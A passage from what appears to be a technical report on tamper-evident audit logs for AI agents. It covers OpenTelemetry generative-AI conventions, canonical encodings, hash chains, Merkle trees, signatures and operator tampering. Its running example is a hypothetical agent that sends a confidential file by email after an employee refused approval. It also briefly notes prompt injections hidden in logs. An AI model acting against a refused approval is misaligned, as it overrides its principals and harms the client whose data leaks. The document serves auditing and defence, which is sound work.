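The hash has to cover the text that defines the meaning, and some existing schema fingerprints do not cover it. Avro reduces a schema to the parts needed for decoding before it computes the fingerprint, which removes field descriptions. If the meaning of level 3 is in a description, the reversal does not change the fingerprint. The common 8-byte version is also a checksum designed to detect accidental changes, so a determined person could construct another schema that matches it.

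Links inside the schema cause a similar problem. If the schema links to a separate page of risk levels, its hash covers the page's address but not its contents. The firm can copy the linked material into the schema before hashing the schema. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for verifiable credentials instead includes the hash of the JSON-LD context that those credentials use.

As with a system prompt, someone must keep the schema's original text as well as its hash. A matching hash does not prove that the software followed the schema. If a bug made the rating program write 3 for harmless emails in November, the record would still match the schema, but the rating would be wrong.

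Writing `"high"` instead of `3` would have added 5 bytes and prevented this reversal. This change would not help if the firm later changed what counts as high, so the schema's hash is useful even when the values are words.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The main attempt to standardize names for AI telemetry comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose data formats many monitoring products share. The project formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The group started with calls to language models and later added agents, tools, message content and evaluation scores. The coding assistants VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code can all export data through OpenTelemetry, as the project's *Inside the LLM Call* explains.

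The basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. Named values called *attributes* hold the span's details. OpenTelemetry defines the spans for model calls and tools in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and those for agents in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Span | Operation | Principal attributes | In the November case |
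|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The employee's whole task |
| `chat` | One call to a model | `gen_ai.provider.name`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The model asks for the email tool |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`; if switched on, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The harness sends the email |

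With the default settings, these spans would show that the agent used its email tool and when, but not the recipient or the file, which are in the tool's arguments. OpenTelemetry makes arguments, results, prompts and replies opt-in because they are often large and sensitive, and firms may want separate access rules for them. This default is sensible for engineers looking for slow calls, but an auditor couldn't tell from these spans whether the email broke the firm's rule. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list also has no attribute for a person's approval, so the firm would have to create and document its own.

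For production systems that handle sensitive or bulky content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. But the last version of the text before the conventions moved to their own repository still listed a common format for that reference as a to-do item. Two firms could therefore follow the conventions and still link to stored emails in ways that only their own engineers understood.

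The conventions also define what some numbers mean, because AI providers use the same terms differently. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, gives the example of input tokens, the units of text that a model reads. OpenAI's count includes tokens that the provider had cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's `input_tokens` excludes them. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and 9,000 come from the cache, OpenAI's figure is 10,000 and Anthropic's is 1,000. OpenTelemetry's attribute should hold the total, so a program that copies Anthropic's figure into it would record 9,000 tokens too few, even though the attribute's name and type would be correct.

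The producer still decides what other values mean. OpenTelemetry notes that an evaluation score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, and provides a separate attribute for a readable label. The provider's name can also be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software that writes the span may record `openai` when another company's model answered. The model names and server address can help an auditor work out which system replied.

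### A renamed attribute and its effects

Version 1.37 of the conventions, released in mid-2025, renamed the provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An audit query that counts the model calls in which `gen_ai.system` is `openai` will miss every record that uses only the new name, so its count will be too low or zero. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, calls such mismatches silent failures in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* because they put zeros in dashboards without any error. In an audit, a false zero is worse than an error message because an auditor can mistake it for a real result.

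Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old output unless a user opts in to the new one. This protects existing users, but it means both vocabularies are in use. In May 2026, according to Groves, OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still used names derived from version 1.28 by default. LiteLLM, a gateway to many model providers, wrote both the old attribute and the new one. An auditor who combines logs from several products has to search for both names and avoid counting the same call twice.

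OpenTelemetry designed a mechanism for changes like this. According to its *Telemetry Schemas*, telemetry should include a *schema URL*, a web address unique to one version of the schema. The file at that address lists what changed between versions. The monitoring company Honeycomb gives the example of `http.status_code`, which was renamed `http.response.status_code`. A reader with data from version 1.20.0 can apply the listed changes in order until the data matches version 1.27.0. According to Honeycomb's product documentation, a component called the schema processor does this automatically by reading the schema URL, fetching the file and renaming the attributes.

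OpenTelemetry's schema files are more useful to engineers than to auditors. OpenTelemetry limits them to changes between versions, so they do not list every valid value of an attribute. Hashing such a file would not have protected the definition of `risk_level`, because the file would not have contained it. An auditor needs a copy of the full attribute list for the version in use.

Renaming an attribute also leaves its value unchanged. The code for the company xAI was `xai` in the old attribute and is `x_ai` in the new one, so data that was simply renamed would contain a provider name that is not on the new list. Honeycomb describes the schema files as immutable once published, but a file's URL is not a hash of its contents, so readers have to trust the publisher not to change it. OpenTelemetry itself does not yet rely on schema files for stability. A moratorium in its *Telemetry Stability*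 document bars libraries from changing stable output, even if they include a schema URL.

Groves also found that Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, used the right names but wrote every value as text, so a program that sorts token counts as text would put "100" before "42". OpenLIT, a monitoring library, attached tool calls to the enclosing span as attributes instead of giving each one its own `execute_tool` span, so a count of those spans would miss them. Some products replaced the standard names with their own before the data reached storage. Groves calls his ranking of these products personal, and several of them may have changed since May. His advice to look at the raw output before believing that a product is compatible is still sound.

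### Whether the conventions are stable

Published accounts disagree about whether the conventions are stable. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the working group had stabilised them that month. The project's own pages do not support this. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the conventions on 5 May 2026, and the old documentation page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers to it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, says the definitions moved in June and reports that the new repository listed them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Holloran found the same status on everything in the repository on 4 December. Shah may have mistaken the move for a stable release. His article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although the project had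 already replaced that attribute.

"Development" means that names can still change, and at least one appears to have changed since the move. The old list has `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` for tokens written to a cache, while Holloran gives the name as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A copy of the new repository's introductory page from late May has a heading for the schema URL with nothing under it (OpenTelemetry, 2026). A firm that adopts the conventions before their first release has no version number to cite, so it should record the exact revision of the repository that its software follows and keep a copy of the definitions with its logs. A link to the old documentation page would already lead an auditor to a notice instead of the definitions.

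### Logs from evaluations

Evaluation frameworks, which run tests on AI models, have their own log formats. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes one log file for each evaluation, either as JSON or as a compressed archive of JSON. It supplies a schema for the log and a Python library that reads both kinds of file. Each file begins with the format's version number and identifies the task, model, settings and revision of the test's code. The test questions follow, each with its messages, tool calls and scores.

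Inspect records prompts, replies and tool arguments by default, whereas OpenTelemetry leaves them out. This makes sense because test prompts seldom contain anyone's private information, and researchers need to see the model's answer to check its score. Inspect also has an approval event type, which records the proposed tool call and the decision on it. If the document agent had run in an Inspect test, the log would have had a place to record what the client wants to know.

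Scores are less self-describing because the exact rule for full marks may exist only in the scoring program's code. The log gives the program's name and its result, often with an explanation. A reader can look up the recorded revision of the code if the repository is public and still exists. The format does not make edits detectable either, since the library that reads a log can also write a changed version.

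### Whether language models make schemas unnecessary

A capable language model can read a messy log, work out what most of the columns mean and answer questions about it in plain English. Keeping whatever text the software prints and leaving a model to interpret it is a good plan for old logs that nobody will ever convert, and for free text such as the body of an email, which no schema can break down into useful fields.

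But a model also needs the schema, because it can only guess at a meaning that nobody wrote down. To work out what `risk_level: 3` meant in November, it could check whether emails at level 3 usually went to an employee for approval. Without such clues it would have to rely on common usage, and higher numbers mean more risk on some common scales and less on others. Groves describes a related problem: models that write telemetry code tend to use the attribute names from before version 1.37, because most existing code does. He advises developers to give them the current documentation.

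Audits also need repeatable answers. A query on structured fields returns the same result each time, though a language model may read the same log differently twice, and the query takes very little compute even for millions of records. An agent's log contains text from outsiders, which may include prompt injections aimed at an AI reader. A program can compare the recipient field with the approved address without interpreting the body of the email.

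Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what structured fields add to search. They planted failures in the synthetic logs and compared text search on plain JSON with lookups on the fields of their own format. On the guardrail query, a text search for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, for a precision of 0.013. On a query about whether a different agent had delegated a destructive action, text search returned all 13 delegation events, of which one was relevant, for a precision of 0.077. The field lookups returned only the relevant record on both queries, for a precision of 1.0. In a separate scenario, a text search for "staging" returned two events, while the lookup returned only the relevant one.

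The gap is so large partly because the text search was crude. The field lookup used the rule's exact name, "destructive_command_check", while the text search used two general words. The plain log was also JSON, so an ordinary JSON query tool might have done much better than a search that ignored the structure. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the queries themselves, that the failures were simulated and that the improvement partly reflects the search tool. They ran each query on a single generated log and did not compare their format with a mature audit system. They also did not test a language model as the reader, so the experiment does not show how well a model would have read the plain log.

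Language models may help schemas more by making them easier to adopt. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents inspects an AI framework, plans how to map its operations to the conventions and writes the code. The agents then run Weaver, an ordinary program that compares the resulting telemetry with the published definitions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. Doing this work by hand for every new framework takes engineers a lot of time, which is one reason so many products still use their own names for telemetry.

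## Detecting changes with hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees

Including a schema's hash in a record protects against a rewritten definition only if the log exposes changes to the record itself. Computer scientists developed most of the methods for exposing such changes in the 1990s and 2000s, for ordinary machine logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose Flight Recorder applies these methods to AI agents, describe its cryptography as standard.

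### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and append-only

These words promise different things. A *tamper-proof* log would be one that nobody can change, and no log on an ordinary disk qualifies.

A *tamper-resistant* log is hard to change. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked machine for this purpose.

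A *tamper-evident* log lets a later check expose any change, but it doesn't prevent the change, and the original content may be permanently lost. Someone also has to carry out the check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue that if the log's keeper knows nobody will audit a particular state of the log, the log is not tamper-evident, whatever its data structure.

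*Append-only* can describe a permission setting that lets software add records but not alter them, which an administrator can switch off. It can also mean that outsiders can verify that each new version of the log contains all of the previous one. Nian and colleagues rank append-only records below hash-chained ones, which makes sense only for the first meaning.

A firm can combine these protections. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

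### One record, several byte sequences

Every method in this section relies on hashes, and a hash depends on the exact bytes of a record. Here are two JSON texts for the email of 3 November:

```
{"time":1793714520,"tool":7,"approval":2,"files":1}
{"tool": 7, "time": 1793714520, "files": 1.0, "approval": 2}
```

Both texts contain the same time, tool, approval code and number of files, but their SHA-256 hashes are different. Suppose the client's lawyer saved the hash of the first text in November, and the firm later moved its logs to a database that rewrites JSON in the second style. The lawyer's check would fail even though nobody had tampered with the logs. After a few false alarms like this, auditors would start to ignore real ones.

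The remedy is a *canonical form*, a single agreed byte sequence for each record. RFC 8785, an internet specification that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, wrote for JSON, works as follows:

1. Remove all spaces and line breaks between elements.
2. Write each number the way JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1.0 becomes 1.
3. Write special characters in strings in one fixed way.
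4. Sort the fields by name, including those inside nested objects.
5. Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for text.

Both texts then become `{"approval":2,"files":1,"time":1793714520,"tool":7}`, and their hashes match.

*Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)* (Bormann and Hoffman, 2020) is the Internet Standard for CBOR, the binary format from the previous section. It allows several encodings of the same data. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025), a draft, narrows them to one by requiring the shortest encoding of each value, a stated length for every list and string, and sorted field names. The names are sorted in their encoded form, which begins with their length, so the email's fields are ordered time, tool, files, approval. The JSON and CBOR forms of one record have different hashes, so a log has to state which form it uses.

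Some differences survive both sets of rules:

| Difference between two copies of a record | RFC 8785 | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Order of fields | Same hash | Same hash |
| 1 and 1.0 | Same hash | Different hashes |
| Neighbouring whole numbers above 2⁵³ | Possibly the same hash | Different hashes |
| "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | Different hashes | Different hashes |
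| A time written with or without ".000" seconds | Different hashes | Different hashes |

The third row is the dangerous one because two different records can end up with the same hash. RFC 8785 treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent all whole numbers above 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. Telemetry often counts time in nanoseconds since 1970, and those counts are now near 1.8 quintillion. At that size the format can represent only every 256th whole number, so software that doesn't check for this could round two nearby times to the same value before hashing them. Rundgren and colleagues tell producers to write such numbers as strings, which avoids the problem if every producer does so.

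The fourth row affects file names and people's names, which can look identical on screen but differ in their bytes. Deterministic CBOR encodes whatever characters the program supplies, so it does not eliminate this problem, contrary to what Bindschaedler and colleagues say. The program has to choose one sequence of characters for each name before it encodes the record. Bormann leaves such decisions to each application's own rules.

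A program that converts dates or numeric strings when it reads them can change the hash, even if the converted values are valid. For example, Rundgren and colleagues show one parser turning "07:45:10Z" into "07:45:10.000Z" and the string "055" into "55".

A firm can avoid most of this by keeping and hashing the exact bytes that the harness first wrote. The auditor's software then checks the hash before interpreting the record. Canonical forms are more useful when records pass through databases and other companies' products, which seldom preserve the original bytes.

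### Hash chains

A separate hash for each record would expose an edit if the auditor had all the hashes, but it would not show that a record had disappeared. A *hash chain* ties the records together. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the records in canonical form. Starting from an agreed constant h₀, such as 32 zero bytes, the harness computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

where ∥ means that one byte sequence follows the other. Each hash covers its own record and, through the previous hash, every record before it.

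Suppose the document agent's session has five records. The agent searched a folder (e₁), read the file (e₂), asked for approval (e₃), received the answer "refused" (e₄) and sent the email anyway (e₅). The log stores each hash next to its record, and an auditor's program recomputes the hashes in order.

- *An edit.* Someone changes e₄ to "approved". The program computes H(h₃ ∥ e₄) from the new text and gets a value that differs from the stored h₄.
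- *A deletion.* Someone removes e₄ and its hash. The program goes from e₃ straight to e₅ and computes H(h₃ ∥ e₅), which differs from the stored h₅.
- *A swap.* Someone puts the answer before the request. The program computes H(h₂ ∥ e₄), which matches neither h₃ nor h₄.

The chain is much weaker at its end. Someone who edits e₅ only has to replace h₅ as well, because no later hash depends on it. Removing both e₅ and h₅ leaves a valid chain of four records.

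Someone can change any record undetected if they also recompute the hashes from that point on. After editing e₄, they compute a new h₄ and then a new h₅, and every check passes. Anyone can do this because the hash function is public and the calculation needs no secret, and even a log with a million records takes only seconds. The change is detectable only if somebody else holds a *checkpoint*, here the original h₅. That single 32-byte hash is enough to reveal a change to any of the five records. The next section discusses who should hold it.

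Agents often make several tool calls at once, but a hash chain has to put every record in a single order. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore send all records through one writer and give simultaneous calls a shared label. Without the label, an auditor might conclude that the agent read a file before it wrote an email, and that the file influenced the email, even though the order of the records shows only which result came back first.

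### Signatures and keys that change with every record

The harness can sign the latest hash, and that one signature covers every earlier record. An outsider who edits the log can recompute the chain but cannot sign the new final hash. However, an intruder who breaks into the machine and copies the signing key can rewrite the entire history and sign it.

Schneier and Kelsey designed a way to protect the records from before a break-in. Their scheme uses a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that software computes from data and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can check the tag, and nobody can feasibly produce it without the key. The machine that writes the log shares its first key, k₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record it then does the following:

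1. It adds the record to the hash chain, which gives hᵢ.
2. It computes the tag tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ) and stores it with the record.
3. It computes the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).
4. It destroys kᵢ.

An intruder who arrives after the fifth record finds k₆. The intruder can hash k₆ repeatedly to get all the later keys, but cannot feasibly compute k₄ from it, because hash functions are one-way, and so cannot make a valid tag for an altered fourth record. The trusted machine still has k₁, from which it can compute every key and check every tag.

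The intruder can still delete records, so the scheme also has to detect a shortened log. The logging machine ends each log with a closing record, which requires the key for its position. If the intruder cuts the log after the third record, a new closing record would require k₄, which the logging machine has already destroyed. If a log has no valid closing record, the trusted machine can detect that records are missing. The trusted machine also needs a record that the log exists, since otherwise an intruder could delete the whole file without a trace, so the two machines exchange messages when the log starts.

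Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because the attacker can make it write anything. An attacker who takes control before step 4 also gets the current key, which exposes the latest record. The scheme suits machines that are often offline. Where a fast and reliable connection exists, they recommend sending each record to the trusted machine as it is written. Most agents already run on connected servers, so this is the better option for many firms.

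Steps 3 and 4 assume that the old key disappears, which was easier to ensure in 1998. Cloud software can now save a running machine's whole memory to disk when it suspends the machine. Anyone who finds a saved copy containing k₃ can compute k₄ and every later key.

The scheme also assumes that the machine's owner is honest when the log is written, a point Kelsey himself made in a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*. A firm that expects a dispute can keep k₁ and rewrite the log later. Evolving keys therefore protect the log from a later intruder but give little assurance to a client who doubts the firm.

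MACs have another drawback in audits, because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If the client's auditor received k₁, the firm could accuse the auditor of making up records. In the same message, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the idea to digital signatures, which Kelsey calls far more practical. An auditor can then check the records with public keys, which can't be used to forge them.

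### Merkle trees

An auditor who wants to check one record against the latest hash of a chain needs every later record, or at least the hash of each. Checking records this way is slow for a large log and may also show the auditor other customers' data. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains.

Let the November session have seven records, with e₆ for the mail server's acceptance of the message and e₇ for the agent's closing report. The tree looks like this:

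```
                    root
               /            \
          N1234              N567
         /     \            /    \
      N12      N34       N56      L7
     /   \    /   \     /   \
   L1    L2  L3   L4   L5   L6
```

Each Lᵢ is the hash of record eᵢ, and each N is the hash of the two values below it. If anyone changes e₄, then L4, N34, N1234 and the root all change. The layout follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), in which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They note that the mechanism would work for any kind of binary data.

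An *inclusion proof* shows that the tree contains a particular record. To prove that e₄ is in the log, the firm gives the auditor e₄ and three hashes: L3, N12 and N567. The auditor, who already has the root, computes:

1. L4 = H(0x00 ∥ e₄)
2. N34 = H(0x01 ∥ L3 ∥ L4)
3. N1234 = H(0x01 ∥ N12 ∥ N34)
4. root = H(0x01 ∥ N1234 ∥ N567)

If the result matches the root, e₄ is the record that the firm committed to. The auditor has not seen the other six records.

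Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. A million records need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof has about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A proof for a billion records has 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 at the start of each hash calculation mark records and inner nodes respectively. Without them, a dishonest firm could log one record and later use it to "prove" that the log contains either of two contradictory records. Let x be a record that reads "employee approved" and y one that reads "employee refused". The firm logs a meaningless 64-byte record that consists of H(x) followed by H(y). Without the prefixes, the hash of this record is H(H(x) ∥ H(y)), which is also the hash of the inner node that would sit above x and y if both were real records. Months later, the firm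 can produce whichever of the two it prefers, with a proof that leads to the correct root, though a careful auditor might notice that the proof is one level too long. With the prefixes, the two calculations start with different bytes, so the record's hash no longer matches the inner node's.

Trees also need a rule for when the number of records is not a power of two. In RFC 9162, the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven records split into four and three. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead repeat the last leaf until the tree is full, so three records have the same root as four records whose last two are identical. The root alone would not reveal an added copy of the last record, but the sequence numbers in their records and the hash chain would.

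A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one. Suppose the client's lawyer saved the root, N1234, when the log had four records. When the log has seven records, the firm sends one more hash, N567, and the lawyer computes H(0x01 ∥ N1234 ∥ N567). If the result equals the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. If the saved root covered only three records, the firm would have to send four hashes (L3, L4, N12 and N567), because three records do not fill a complete branch. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof for n records contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million records.

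These proofs let outsiders check that a log is append-only, but only between two roots that the same person has seen. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can still show different versions to different readers, which is called *equivocation*.

### Trees compared with plain chains

Crosby and Wallach measured the difference on 80 million events from ordinary system logs. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their tree needed about 3 kilobytes. This is more than the arithmetic above gives, partly because their proofs also include the path to the newest record.

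Adding a record to a chain takes one hash calculation however long the log is, while adding one to a tree may take several. Crosby and Wallach call this advantage fleeting, because with a chain every auditor must eventually receive every event. Signing takes far more computation than updating either structure. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core when it signed the log's state after each event, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

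For a single agent session with a few hundred records, a hash chain is simpler than a Merkle tree and works just as well, since the auditor will probably read the whole session anyway. A tree is worth using when one log covers many customers or when the auditor should see only a few records.

An auditor can also use a tree to check that a firm has not left out any relevant records. This matters for claims about many actions, such as the claim that a person approved every external email in March. In Crosby and Wallach's method, each external email would have a flag, as would every node of the tree with a flagged record below it. The hashes cover the flags. The firm returns the flagged records and a single hash for each branch that has none. The auditor confirms that each omitted branch is unflagged and that the records and hashes combine to the known root. The same method works with numbers.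 If each node holds the largest payment below it, an auditor can ask for all payments above €10,000 and check that none are missing.

The designer has to choose the flags before the log starts, so an auditor with a new question can't get such a proof. The answer also depends on whether the harness flagged each email correctly. In the November case, if the harness had classed the client's competitor as an internal address, the proof would be valid but would omit the email.

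### The Flight Recorder's overhead

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of these protections for agents. They generated 10,000 synthetic events, such as file reads, shell commands, approvals and requests to other agents, and recorded them in five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. They repeated the measurement 30 times on one Apple computer.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event |
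|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Eight-group schema in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed roots for a public blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

According to the paper's table, the full system takes a total of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper's summary mistakenly presents the totals as what the system "adds". Most of the extra space comes from the richer schema, and most of the extra time comes from the chain. The prototype is written in Python, and a compiled program could probably hash such small records much faster.

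The long delays in the last two rows occur at every hundredth event, when the recorder builds a tree and, in the full system, signs its root. The figures exclude the time to send the root to the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues would send it in the background so that the agent does not have to wait.

They also replayed five recorded sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4. These sessions contained only 38 events, with no approvals or delegations, so they are weak evidence about overhead in real use. But at the speeds in the table, logging 1,000 tool calls in a day would take an agent about a third of a second, mostly for signing ten roots. A single call to a language model often takes several seconds, so the overhead could be a hundred times higher without mattering much.

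### The tampering tests

In a second experiment, Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four attacks at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events and ran the checking program once per case. Eight of the positions were spread evenly through the log, and the other two were the last two events.

| Attack | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
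| Delete a record | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two records | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Equivocate | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The checker raised no false alarms. The chain missed only edits and deletions of the last record, as expected from its construction. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions were tested. Testing all 10,000 positions would have given 99.99%, but the chain would still miss an edit or deletion of the email if it were the last record in the log.

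The trees detected changes to the last record because the recorder had stored that record's hash separately when it completed the batch. A plain chain with a separately stored final hash would have detected them too. The log's 10,000 records also filled complete batches of 100. If the log had ended at record 10,050, the last 50 records would have had no tree unless the recorder closed the unfinished batch early.

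These attacks were also fairly naive. The chain caught the edits in the middle of the log only because the attacker did not recompute the later hashes. Someone who controls the disk could recompute both the chain and the trees, and no check would fail without an outside copy to compare against. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their detection rates hold only with the evidence they assume, and that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

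Only the full configuration detected equivocation. Each version of a forked log is internally valid, so a checker with only one version has nothing to compare it with. The full system detected the fork by comparing the second version with roots it had already published.

Someone could also delete an entire batch of 100 records, including its tree. To make this detectable, the design links the batch roots in a second hash chain. The recorder publishes Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of batch t. If a batch is missing, the next published value won't match the one recomputed from the remaining records. The study did not compare this design with alternatives such as signed summary files or timestamps from an outside service, so it cannot show whether this combination is better than simpler ones.

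### When the cryptography ages

A log may be needed for longer than the cryptography protecting it stays secure. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey listed DES among suitable encryption methods and SHA-1 among suitable hash functions. That July, a purpose-built machine found a DES key by trial and error in less than three days. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

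A signature stops being reliable evidence as soon as someone can forge it. Suppose a firm signs its log in 2026 and someone discovers in 2033 how to forge that type of signature. The firm's signature still passes every check, but so would a forgery made in 2033 and dated 2026, and an auditor can no longer tell the two apart.

Renewed timestamps solve this if the firm obtains them in time. A timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that it saw a certain hash at a certain time. Let h be the log's final hash:

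- In 2026, a service using signature scheme A issues T₁ = Sign_A(h, 2026).
- In 2031, while A is still sound, a service using a newer scheme B issues T₂ = Sign_B(h, T₁, 2031).

In 2036, after A has failed, an auditor checks T₂ and learns that T₁ already existed in 2031. Nobody could forge A's signatures in 2031, so T₁ is genuine and the log existed in 2026. If the firm waits until 2034 to renew, the new timestamp proves only that the signature existed in 2034, when anyone could have forged it.

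One timestamp on a root covers every record beneath it, so renewing it takes very little work. If the hash function is weakening, the firm also has to hash the original data again with a new one. A million 512-byte records come to about half a gigabyte, which takes seconds to hash. The firm also has to rehash any attachments, system prompts and schemas that the log refers to only by hash, which is impossible if it has thrown them away.

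Hash functions tend to fail more gradually than signatures. The SHA-1 attack lets someone create two files with the same hash, but not find a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. An honest record from before the attack therefore remains protected, but a dishonest firm could have prepared two versions of a new record with the same hash. Quantum computers also threaten hashes much less than signatures. A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most software uses today, but the best known quantum attack on SHA-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to match a given hash.

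The signature schemes that replace RSA and elliptic-curve signatures may also turn out to have weaknesses. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in ML-DSA than in RSA, which is much older.

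Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, but the agency did not disclose it until 1997. Agencies may also know of attacks they have not published, so a firm cannot tell from public information how long its current signatures will last.

A firm that must keep logs for ten years should therefore not rely on a single signature scheme. It can sign each root twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, another US standard whose security depends only on hash functions. The smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, about fifteen times the size of a Flight Recorder event, so signing every record this way would waste storage. Signing once per batch of 100 records adds about 79 bytes per record.

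Each signature and hash should also be labelled with its algorithm, so that the firm can replace an algorithm without redesigning the log. Laurie and colleagues made this change in the second version of Certificate Transparency, which takes its permitted algorithms from public registries. For existing logs, the urgent step is to obtain a timestamp under a newer scheme before the old signatures fail, because a timestamp cannot be backdated.

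## Guarding the log against the party that keeps it

The firm that runs the document agent writes the log, stores it and holds the signing keys. It also has the most to lose if the client is right about the email of 3 November. Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures expose changes made by an outsider, but the firm can alter the log and then recompute all of them.

### Three changes that pass every check

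Suppose the client complains on 1 December. The session has seven records, and the fourth holds the employee's answer, "refused". The firm could improve its position in three ways.

- *Rewriting.* The firm changes e₄ to "approved", recomputes h₄ to h₇ and signs the new h₇. The hashes match, and the signature is genuine because the firm made it with its own key. The firm's software also wrote the times in the records, so nothing in the file shows that someone calculated these hashes in December.
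- *Truncation.* The firm deletes e₄ to e₇ and signs h₃. The log now ends with the request for approval, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Schneier and Kelsey's closing record doesn't help, because a firm that kept the first key can compute the key for any position.
- *Equivocation.* The firm keeps both versions. It shows the client the one with "approved", to prove that it followed its own rule. It shows the agent's vendor the one with "refused", to claim damages for faulty software. Each copy is consistent with itself, and neither reader has seen the other's.

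*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls and keeps a hash-chained log on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't edit the log. But Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full rights to the database could rewrite the whole log, and that this is detectable only if the latest hash is also stored elsewhere.

The usual remedy is therefore to keep a checkpoint outside the firm. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder of the same name, whose checkpoints consist of the number of records and the latest hash. If the client had received "7, h₇" on 3 November, the rewritten log would have the wrong hash and the shortened one would have too few records. Equivocation could still succeed if the vendor had received a different pair and never compared it with the client's. Zorz points out that a checkpoint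 stored by the operator proves nothing to a customer. This argument is correct, although the recorder's developer, Brian Kuan, has a financial interest in it because he plans to charge others for storing their checkpoints.

A checkpoint covers only the records that existed when the firm made it. Until the next one, the firm can change new records freely.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage does not allow a file to be overwritten or deleted until a set date, so it can preserve the original record, which a checkpoint cannot do. An internal auditor who suspects an engineer of editing e₄ can read what the firm stored in November.

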